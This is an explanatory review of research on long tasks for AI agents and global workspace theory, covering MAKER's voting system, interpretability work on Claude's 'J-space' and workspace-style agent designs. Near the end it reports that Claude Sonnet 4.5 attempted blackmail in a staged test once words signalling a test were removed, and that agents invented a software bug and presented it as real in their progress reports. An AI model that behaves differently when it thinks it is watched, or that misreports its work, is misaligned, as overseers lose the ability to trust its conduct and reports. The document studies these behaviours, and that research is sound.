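The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, each smaller than the one below. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

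In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to the model for every move, giving it a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which an ordinary program copies into the next call.

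No call sees the history, so the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate. But one wrong position would still ruin everything after it. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, three identical replies settle the matter. If one reply disagrees, the winner needs four. When the model is right with probability p and there is a single rival answer, the chance of accepting the right one is

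1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of a perfect run without voting. A voting margin of k = 2 raises that chance to 35%, and k = 3 raises it to 99.9%. Even a model that gets one move in ten wrong would have about a 98% chance with k = 8. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long takes little more than ten times as much computation.

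This arithmetic works only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce a long sequence of moves, two calls would rarely produce the same correct sequence, and the computation needed to find a winner would grow exponentially with the sequence's length. A coding assistant that picks the most common of several complete programs is voting on much larger units.

Voting also fails if the model tends to make the same mistake each time. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sample moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few positions were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes became confused and circular. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER discarded any reply that was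 longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which can lead voting to the wrong answer.

The million-step result is less general than it sounds. People chose the strategy, divided the task into moves and decided what information each call needed. Every move had one right answer, which a program could compare letter by letter. The researchers did this to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. They acknowledge that a few lines of code would also solve the puzzle. By contrast, a programmer with a 27-hour debugging job has no list of steps to hand out.

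Still, MAKER performs two parts of executive control. It maintains the goal by pasting the strategy into every call, and it monitors conflict, in the sense psychologists use, by counting votes. It stops early if the answers agree and otherwise collects more before acting. MAKER has no shared store that broadcasts to specialised processes, and the model making a move gets no information about the vote.

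Workspace theorists can accept all of this, because their theory has never required a workspace for routine work. In the 1998 simulation of the Stroop task, workspace activity dropped whenever the specialised processors could do the task without it. Moving disks by a supplied rule is routine work, however long it lasts. MAKER rules out the idea that a task needs conscious access just because it is long.

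### Fermat's Last Theorem

Writing proofs is much less routine. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

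A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions and results the checker has already accepted. An agent can still waste time by misremembering a lemma or reaching a false conclusion, but the mistake won't get into the finished proof. This is a stronger safeguard than MAKER's voting, because the checker rejects an error even when every call makes the same one, while a vote would accept it.

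Agents pass the project's state to one another through written records. Once the checker has accepted a lemma, any other agent can build on it without knowing how the first agent proved it, or whether that agent spent hours on wrong approaches first. The checker filters mistakes out of the library of accepted lemmas, whereas the model in the running-sum experiment read all its past mistakes in its own history.

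A checker can't verify that a formal definition captures what mathematicians mean by it, so somebody has to read the definitions and the final statement. The agents were working from an existing proof, with the main ideas supplied by Wiles and others, and their goal never changed. But published proofs skip many steps that experts consider obvious, and a checker accepts none of these gaps. Filling them means finding the right earlier results and combining them in ways that nobody had written down. Dehaene still thinks that people need conscious access to combine information along such chains of steps.

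### Fewer errors, or better recovery

Horizons could have grown because agents make fewer mistakes or because they recover from more of them. Hamilton's analysis seems to support the first explanation. According to Ord, the curve's shape parameter has stayed near 0.6 as models improved, and the gains came from a lower failure rate at every task length. Newer models' curves are no closer in shape to the human one.

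A success curve shows only the errors that make a task fail, so an agent that breaks something and repairs it ten minutes later looks the same as one that never broke it. Kwa and colleagues also read the transcripts, and they attributed the growth in task length mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. In the failed runs they examined, GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed, while the later model o1 rarely did. Perseveration, at least in its crudest form, was already becoming less common before agents could complete the longest tasks.

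Training probably explains much of both changes. Reinforcement learning suits code and mathematics because a program can check the results, and horizons have grown most in these fields. This training would also explain why the Qwen3 thinking models did not copy their own errors in the running-sum task. If adding a workspace were the main cause, the improvement should have spread more evenly to tasks that need judgement.

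Outside support can also greatly reduce failures without any change to the model, most clearly in the Hanoi experiment. Leading models fail after a few dozen moves when they work alone, while a small model completes a million moves inside MAKER. Meyerson and colleagues found that small models made single moves about as accurately as more advanced thinking models, so the difference came from how MAKER used them.

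METR's tasks fall in between. Nobody divides them up for the agent, but the agent can run its code and read the error messages. The coding agents in *LH-Bench* recovered far more often when they had a clear error message. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers may therefore depend on how often the agent learns from its environment that it is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same tasks and withholding the compiler until the end. They could run the same experiment on the Fermat project by having agents write whole chapters before anyone runs the checker.

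Written records have had more mixed results. A short reminder kept Serval's model counting correctly, but Claude Opus 4.8's notes about its shop in *MerchantBench* prolonged a bad policy. A record's usefulness depends on the quality of its entries, and the shop had no equivalent of the checker that screened entries in the Fermat project.

### Two ways to read the long tasks

The simplest conclusion is that long tasks don't require a workspace, since agents progressed from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks without developers having to add a broadcast mechanism. On this reading, the failures in the earlier experiments came from limited skill, bad examples in the context and poor feedback, and they become less common as developers address each of these.

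The other reading is that notes and checkers supply a workspace's functions from outside. People do something similar when they write a shopping list or ask a colleague to check their figures. The accepted lemmas form a store that every agent can read, and the checker notices errors that the agents would miss. An agent might then lack a workspace and still belong to a larger system that has the benefits of one. (Some philosophers go further and say that agent programs already contain a workspace, an argument for a later section.)

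If the agents don't need a workspace, their performance should decline gradually when the supports are removed. If the supports were substituting for a workspace, the agents should fail as before, losing track of the goal and building on unnoticed errors. The Hanoi result fits the second prediction, since models without MAKER collapse abruptly. The weak results on judgement tasks also fit it, though training explains them at least as well.

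The second reading limits what workspace theory can explain about control. The substitutes in MAKER are a copied instruction and a counter, and neither has limited capacity or broadcasts anything. If they can maintain a goal and respond to conflict, then broadcasting is only one way to achieve control, perhaps the one human brains use. Dehaene and Naccache could accept this, since their evidence comes from people and animals, but it would make the absence of a workspace a much weaker explanation of why an agent fails.

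The second reading also fits METR's long tasks poorly. During a debugging job, the agent decides for itself when to make a note, when to run a test and whether a surprising result means its plan was wrong. A file can hold the instruction about invoices from 2024 indefinitely, but something still has to consult it when the agent reaches file 31. An ordinary program does that in MAKER, but the model has to do it in a 27-hour task. Whatever serves as a workspace in such a task, or substitutes for one, must therefore be partly inside the model.

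## Claude's internal workspace and what happens when it is disabled

People can usually report what they are conscious of, and psychologists studying conscious access rely on these reports more than on any other sign. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a similar sign to look for a workspace in Claude. They searched for internal patterns that make Claude ready to say a particular word. They found that Claude also reasons with these patterns, and that removing them damages several abilities that workspace theory assigns to conscious access. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also drifted from its goal in the hedge-fund simulation.

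### Reading words the model has not written

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. After the last layer, a fixed set of weights turns the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. The lists in the middle layers contain the model's intermediate work in a form people can't read.

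Gurnee's group translated them with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a tiny change to the list at one layer would change the final list, at the same token and at every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

lens = softmax(W × norm(J × h(layer)))

Here h is the list of numbers, and J is a matrix that estimates what a middle-layer list contributes to the final one. The norm step rescales the result, W contains the model's own weights for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The lens therefore ranks the words that a pattern makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

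Averaging over many texts separates the words the model could produce in general from those it is about to produce in one text. A pattern for France might lead to "Paris" in one text and "wine" in another, but its most consistent effect across texts should be to make "France" more likely.

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, a pattern that the lens decodes as that token. The J-space consists of the patterns that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The lens's output makes little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and the last few layers mostly prepare the next token. The layers in between are the candidate workspace.

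One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

### Report, reasoning and routine

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties that theorists associate with conscious access. People can report what they are conscious of, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it, and use it for many purposes, but they don't need it for routine tasks.

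To test report, they asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before Claude gave that answer, and when they swapped in "rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby. To test reasoning, they used 50 questions like the one about the spider. Swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

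The researchers also checked whether the effect depended on the J-space or whether any pattern for the same concept would have worked. They split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped one part at a time. A swap counted as a success in the naming test if the new item became one of the five most likely answers, and in the reasoning test if the new answer became the most likely one.

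| Test | Part of the representation inside the J-space | Success when swapping that part | Success when swapping the rest | The same, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

A small part of each representation therefore had most of the influence, and most of the remaining influence also passed through the J-space.

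The evidence for broadcasting, in which many processes use one stored item, is more uneven. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, and swaps between number words never worked. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens doesn't find the patterns Claude uses for them.

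The researchers tested routine processing by giving Claude eight passages and swapping the pattern for each passage's language. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude said a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, including the ones the swap didn't affect. A word can therefore be in the J-space without the model using it for the current task.

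These swaps are stronger evidence than cutting a connection. A later process combined "ant" with knowledge of how many legs ants have. He and Wu look for this pattern when they test whether a network uses its workspace.

### Keeping one thing in mind while writing another

In a test closer to executive control, Claude had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Claude copied the sentence correctly and wrote nothing about fruit or arithmetic.

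Much of this apparent goal maintenance during distraction is probably priming. Without any instruction, the target almost never reached the top of the lens's list. Merely mentioning it in the prompt put it there on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it added only a little. The evidence that Claude can keep a concept out of its workspace is better, because the target appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it.

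Prompts such as "whatever you do, do not think about X" left X in the J-space about as often as merely mentioning X did. People have similar difficulty when told not to think of a white bear.

Claude could hold two unrelated concepts during the copying task with almost no loss in performance. Holding a concept while working out a sum was harder. The answer to the sum reached the top five words in 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and in 72% when Claude also had to keep a concept in mind. The answer and the concept rarely appeared at the same token. An agent that has to remember a restriction while working out a total might have the same difficulty, though the drop here was moderate and the task lasted only one sentence.

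### "Damn" and "BUT"

Gurnee's group examined failed suppression more closely with 40 concepts, most of them famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the version from before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, and the forbidden concept appeared in the J-space of both on nearly every trial.

In the trained assistant, words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

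The researchers tentatively interpret this as a trace of self-monitoring. That would matter for the prediction that a system without a workspace fails to notice its errors or act on them. But suppression failed almost every time, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The researchers acknowledge that the words may be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the lapse. The presence of "damn" in the J-space shows only that the model was ready to use the word, not that it was frustrated. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), states that the findings don't show whether Claude feels anything.

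Another experiment shows more clearly that a model can represent a conflict without acting on it. The researchers found pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, where Claude clearly preferred one. They then wrote the start of Claude's answer for it, choosing the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space immediately afterwards. Claude still argued for the less preferred option in 88% of cases, and in most of the others it stopped writing.

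When Claude was given the start of an answer that contained a factual error, or that gave an imaginary person an obviously wrong preference, it corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case. The difference probably comes from training, since an assistant learns to correct false statements but has little reason to insist on its own preferences. Still, the "BUT" result, from a model with a candidate workspace, fits the second half of the prediction about errors surprisingly well.

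### What ablation spares

If the J-space functions as a workspace, silencing it should impair flexible reasoning and leave routine skills intact. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. They did this across a narrow, medium or wide band of layers and tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and grammar, or find an answer in a passage. The model remained fluent, and its predictions changed much less on ordinary text than on reasoning problems. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The ablated model was also much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets.

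Removing ten directions leaves many in place, since about 25 are typically active at once. Anthropic's summary therefore overstates the removal by describing it as "deleting the J-space entirely". A complete removal could do more damage, or could affect tasks the model could still do after this one.

The division between flexible and routine tasks is also less clear than the theory suggests. Translation and trivia don't obviously need more deliberate thought than a multiple-choice exam. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if the model can still do it after the ablation. But that definition would make the claim that ablation spares automatic tasks true whatever the results.

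Ablating the J-space did much less harm to Claude's performance on school mathematics problems when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written text holds intermediate steps that the J-space would otherwise carry. Agents usually write as they work, so an agent with a damaged J-space might keep functioning for longer than these short tests imply.

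### Naming France and avoiding it

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test that sets an instruction against a habitual response. In Gurnee and colleagues' version, Claude reads a sentence that describes a country without naming it, such as one mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude then has to name either that country or a different one. To name a different one, it has to avoid the answer that the sentence makes easiest to give.

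The researchers kept 63 items on which Claude had at least an 85% chance of naming the implied concept when asked for it and at most a 15% chance of naming it when told to avoid it. For each item, they then removed the concept's direction from either the early or the late part of the workspace band.

Removing the concept from the late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as expected if those layers prepare the answer. Removing it from the early layers barely changed naming but made failures to avoid the word about five times as common. The starting rate was low, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that Claude usually failed. Removing another concept from the same category at equal strength raised failures only slightly, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase.

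Removing "France" from Claude's workspace makes Claude say "France" more often when it is trying to avoid the word. To avoid a word, the model has to represent that word, while the clues in the sentence can apparently lead to the familiar answer by another route. Similarly, the network in the 1998 Stroop simulation read the word instead of naming the ink color whenever its workspace pattern lapsed.

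Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space also impaired Claude's ability to predict the last word of a sequence from the first when other words separated them, but not when the two were adjacent.

### The theory's authors respond

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They accept that the J-space meets their criterion for global availability, because the model can report its contents and use them flexibly. They see only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring, and they think training as an assistant added these to a workspace that the base model already had. If they are right, global availability can develop without self-monitoring.

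The result supports their own theory, so they are not neutral judges. They also exchanged drafts with Anthropic and suggested several of the tests, and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft of the commentary. However, they describe the differences between the J-space and the human workspace in detail.

The evidence for ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, is incomplete. For 16 pairs of countries, Gurnee's group blended the model's internal codes for the two names in varying proportions and put the blends into 40 ordinary sentences. Activity in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the model, it settled close to the code for one country or the other. This is a kind of threshold, but activity outside the J-space also became all-or-nothing, only somewhat less sharply. The experiment also doesn't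 show the self-amplifying feedback that sustains ignition in the brain.

The lack of such feedback is the most important difference for long tasks. A human workspace can keep a thought active without new input, but Claude processes each token in a single pass through its layers and then stops until the next one. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers can imitate a few rounds of feedback, and that a model reading its own output forms a kind of loop. But that loop runs through text, so at each new token the model has to reconstruct from the context any part of a goal it hasn't written down.

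They also stress that Claude has no lasting episodic memory, because a conversation doesn't change the model's connections. An agent's context can partly make up for this within one run, as long as the relevant text stays in it.

### Doubts about the lens and the label

Anthropic also invited comments from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense, connecting specialised modules that all receive the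 same broadcast.

Butlin and his co-authors consider the evidence for the weakest claim strong and the evidence for a single stream suggestive. The lens selects patterns for their effect on future words, so the patterns might have little else in common. For example, one could be used for arithmetic and another for storytelling, each through its own connections. The strongest claim goes further than the evidence, since Gurnee and colleagues don't show that Claude has separate modules for a workspace to connect. Butlin and his co-authors still think "global workspace" is an acceptable name, and they remain very uncertain whether Claude has felt experience.

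Their objection would be weaker if the same parts of the model carried most J-space contents from one token to another. Gurnee's group found some evidence of this when they disabled the 1% of attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) that seemed most specialised for J-space contents. The rate at which Claude could report a concept that the researchers had planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the measurements used to select these heads are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space.

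Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. He explains this memory without relying on a theory of consciousness, by pointing out that a model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the results of the early ones. If many parts of the network need the same concept, it is efficient for them all to represent it in the same way, much as programmers agree on a standard format for data that several programs use.

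This account explains the spider result just as well, without predicting limited capacity or ignition. But the two explanations are compatible. Baars took the idea of a workspace from programs that solved problems by sharing information, and a common code may be how a network develops a workspace.

Nanda's group repeated parts of the research on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, tests that told the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so those results don't show that the model was using the middle step. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to Qwen's weaker abilities or to mistakes in the replication.

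The lens is also limited because it can name only single-token concepts and produces an unordered list of words. For the invoice agent, it might show "2024" and "rename", but not whether the model had connected them as "do not rename files from 2024". Gurnee and colleagues describe experimental versions that can read longer phrases, but these need more compute and have their own faults.

Ablation can also affect behaviour by changing what the model writes. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario designed to tempt it into doing so. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model. Nanda points out that the ablation may also have stopped the model from writing these words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards.

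### A workspace that doesn't keep the goal

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a J-space and still failed to return to its assigned goal after trading for a long time in pursuit of a different one. Failure on a long task is therefore poor evidence that a system has no workspace. Someone who thinks the J-space falls short of a full workspace could reject this conclusion, but would then have to explain which missing feature causes the failure. The best candidate is self-sustained activity, since global workspace theory relies on it to keep a goal active.

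Claude may have a workspace that shares information well but doesn't hold on to it. Gurnee's group tested how long contents last by giving Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two at a single layer. Words from one category, such as animals, stayed much longer. When the list changed to another category, the new topic, rather than the passage of time, displaced the old words within a few items.

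The trading results look similar, since trading for the other goal did far more damage than an empty gap of the same length. Perhaps these trades fill the J-space with the wrong goal, just as colours replace animals there. This is a guess, because a goal is much more complex than a list of words, and Claude can still retrieve the instruction from its context whenever something prompts it to.

The difficulty may therefore be bringing the goal back at the right moment. In another experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It supplied one whether or not the researchers asked about grammar, but the word "adjective" entered the J-space only when they asked it to name the part of speech. Claude seems to load into the J-space what the current question requires. At file 31 of the invoice run, Claude needs a supplier and a date, and nothing on the page prompts it to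 check whether an exception applies.

A model doesn't always act on an answer it can state. In one transcript that Gurnee and colleagues used to test the lens, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. It reached 24 several times and firmly stated that this was the answer, but it kept writing 48 and gave 48 as its final answer. Loading the right content into the J-space may therefore not be enough to prevent drift.

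### Removing and adding

The fourth prediction was that removing a workspace produces the failures seen in agents and adding one repairs them. The ablations support the first part for short tasks. Silencing the J-space destroyed multi-step reasoning, and removing one concept from it led Claude to give a habitual answer instead of following an instruction. The preliminary result on longer sequences suggests that Claude also becomes worse at linking information across a gap.

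None of these tests shows an agent losing its goal. The ablations also damage so many abilities that an ablated agent would probably fail for ordinary reasons, such as being unable to summarise the news it had read. To support the prediction, an ablation would have to leave the agent competent at each step and still make it drift from its goal.

Gurnee and colleagues changed what was in Claude's workspace, though they didn't add a workspace to a model that lacked one. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Then, without interrupting to ask for reflections, they tested it on 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Haiku had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the bug was invented) to 1 (presenting it as real), its average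 score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after.

After the training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space at the end of these transcripts. When the researchers removed 176 such words, the score rose again to 0.22, but removing them had no effect on the untrained model. On 100 short role-playing tests, removing similar words reversed only part of the improvement. The contents of the J-space late in a long transcript can therefore influence what an agent does next, at least when it reports on its work.

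### Following a goal through a run

Those transcripts come from tests of honesty, not tests of whether an assigned goal stayed available. To study drift, researchers could read the J-space just before each buy or sell order in the hedge-fund task. They would need pairs of runs with the same news and holdings but opposite instructions, because words like "emissions" will appear in the J-space whenever the news mentions them, whatever the goal. The difference between the paired readings would show how strongly the assigned goal was present at each decision.

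If the goal faded from the J-space shortly before the agent began to buy the wrong stocks, that would suggest the workspace had lost it. If the goal stayed there while the agent drifted, the problem would be how the agent acts on what is available to it. The goal might also usually be missing from the J-space, even in successful runs. Baars would have expected this, since in his theory goals mostly work from outside the workspace.

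Readings alone would not show that the J-space keeps the agent on course, because "Spanish" was in the J-space even when Claude made no use of it. Researchers would also have to restore the assigned goal to the J-space just before an order in a drifting run, and remove it in a steady one. If the J-space keeps the agent on course, restoring the goal should improve its trades and removing it should make it drift. Inserting or removing an unrelated concept at the same strength should have neither effect. To address Nanda's objection, they could keep the agent's written reasoning the same in both versions and let only the final order vary.

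The method is feasible for models other than Claude. Nanda's group built a rough lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight specialised chips. Qwen3-235B, which drifted in most of the trading tests, is smaller.

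## Agents and networks built around a workspace

The J-space experiments changed or removed something Claude already had. To test whether adding a workspace fixes failures on long tasks, researchers have to build one. Some designers have arranged several calls to a language model around a shared store of text. Other researchers have trained small networks whose parts exchange information through a workspace.

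### How close language agents come

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that if global workspace theory is true, engineers could easily make language agents phenomenally conscious, meaning that the agents would have felt experience. They consider it uncontroversial that such agents would also have conscious access, which is the part that matters for long tasks.

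They start from functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if it processes information in the right way, whatever it is made of. They then ask what the right way would be if workspace theory were true, and arrive at four conditions.

1. The system contains modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules' contents compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace. Both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence what gets in.
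3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these contents, in ways that make them more coherent with one another and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

Unlike Baars and Dehaene, they don't require the workspace to be small. They think someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's test case is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which GPT-3.5 runs each character. Everything a character observes, believes or plans goes into one long text file. A retrieval function picks out important, recent and relevant entries, and the model uses them to decide what the character does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents fall short of having a global workspace, because information doesn't have to compete to enter the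 file and it isn't clear that the agents have separate modules.

Their proposed repair splits the file into a module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. Periodically, a function selects the 10 most salient observations and the 40 highest-ranked beliefs, desires and plans, which it allows into a central workspace. The workspace makes plans, chooses an action and sends the results back to the modules. This requires only ordinary programming and no changes to the language model.

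Suppose the invoice agent worked this way and had collected hundreds of notes. At file 31, the rule about 2024 would need one of the 40 places. Its recency score would be low, so it would need a high score for importance or for relevance to the page. The language model assigns those scores, so the design still relies on the model to detect that an old rule applies to the current file, which is what the agent failed to do.

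### Objections, and what a failure would mean

One objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. A circuit of about five neurons, with two for sensing, two for a "workspace" and one to move a limb, would come close to meeting them, and it is hard to believe that it would be conscious. Another objection is that workspace theory explains which information is conscious within a person, not which systems are conscious.

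Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sympathise with both objections, but reply that objectors should name the ingredient that people have and language agents lack. They consider the abilities to represent, think and act as an agent, and argue that language agents have all three. Their challenge is fair, but they consider only ingredients that fit their functionalist approach, which rules out a biological requirement from the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that anyone who finds it absurd that such an agent is conscious can instead count that against workspace theory.

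The five-neuron circuit meets or nearly meets the four conditions, but it could not run a shop for a year. Meeting them therefore can't be enough for success on long tasks, because a workspace's usefulness depends on the modules it connects.

As written, the third condition requires the workspace to improve coherence over time, and an agent can meet it and still lose its goal. If an agent of this design drifted, that would suggest looking at its relevance scores, the model's skill or the quality of its notes. A defender could instead say that the agent had failed the third condition because its contents did not stay coherent. But a missing workspace could not then explain the drift, because the drift would be the only evidence that the workspace was missing.

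### Scoring agents by their design

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) derives six markers from global workspace theory and rates systems on each as absent, weak, partial or strong. The underlying models of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek get "partial" for a shared state, for parallel users of that state and for selection. They get "weak" for limited capacity and "absent" for the two markers that matter most on long tasks, which are keeping contents across interruptions and letting a goal control selection and action. Adding tools and memory raises some ratings. GPT, for example, rises to "partial" on both persistence and goal control.

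Five systems designed with workspace theory in mind score much higher, and two of them are rated "strong" on all six markers. One of the two is a design that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described but did not build. By the paper's own rules, "strong" requires robust evidence across several kinds of test, which an unbuilt design can't supply. The ratings of the underlying models were also inferred from their general architecture, before Anthropic reported the J-space. The scores are a useful guide to what the designers intended, but they don't measure how well the systems perform.

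### A broadcast hub that nobody has tested

Shang goes further than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini by supplying prompts, an algorithm and code for a system called Global Workspace Agents. In each cycle, one call to a language model decides what to look up in long-term memory, a second proposes several thoughts, a third scores them from −5 to +5, and a fourth picks the winner and decides whether to reply or keep thinking. The winning thought enters a short-term memory that feeds every call in the next cycle.

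Two features address failures that agents really have. To prevent drift, the program inserts a fixed text called the "Core Self" at every cycle. It keeps this text apart from the short-term memory, which it condenses into a summary when it grows too long. That seems wise, because summaries of this kind can silently drop an agent's constraints, as *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns. To break loops, the program makes the proposing model more random when its thoughts become too uniform:

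randomness = base + α × e^(−βH)

Here α and β are constants, and H is an entropy calculated from how closely a thought matches different clusters of thoughts. H is low when the thought clearly belongs to one cluster. But a thought can clearly belong to one cluster without repeating an earlier thought, so the formula as written could also disrupt an agent that was making progress on a single topic.

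Shang reports no experiments, so there is no evidence that the system does better on long tasks, or on any task. The sample Core Self describes a curious, honest character named Gwawa but includes no task. Repeating a text at every cycle also may not keep an agent on task, since repeating the full rules made Serval's model perform worse.

### Searching for a dripping sink

The trained networks are much smaller than any of these agents, but researchers have at least measured what they do. In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (2024), Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained an agent to move through 3D scans of real buildings and find an object by its sound, such as a dripping sink. The sound stops after a while, so the agent has to remember what it heard. In the workspace version, an attention mechanism selects what enters a central memory, which broadcasts its contents back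 to the vision and hearing modules. The comparison network had similar modules and a central memory, but no such attention or broadcast.

The workspace agent found the object about 80% of the time at nearly every memory size. The comparison network did worse with a small memory but matched the workspace agent with a larger one. Enlarging the workspace did not significantly improve performance, and the researchers concluded that the task needs too little memory to test capacity. They say a workspace may offer only a trivial advantage, but they think it more likely that the published criteria for a workspace omit whatever makes it useful.

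The researchers could also read the type of object from the agent's central memory while the sound was playing, but accuracy dropped abruptly once the sound stopped, with or without a workspace. The type of object is the closest thing in this task to an assigned goal, and the workspace did not preserve it in a readable form. The agents often succeeded anyway, perhaps because they were already close enough to see the object or had remembered a direction instead.

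### Adding by ones

In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) gave a network the task of adding two numbers by repeatedly adding one, then reporting only the last digit of the sum. To add 4 to 8, an input module puts 8 in the workspace, an increment module adds one four times, changing it to 9, 0, 1 and 2, and an output module reports 2. A router, a small network with its own memory, learns which module to connect at each step.

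With hand-designed modules, the network got every sum right. With images of handwritten digits and a trained increment module, it got 90.0% right. This second version often kept adding after it had given its answer, but the extra steps didn't change the answer because the router no longer sent their results to the output.

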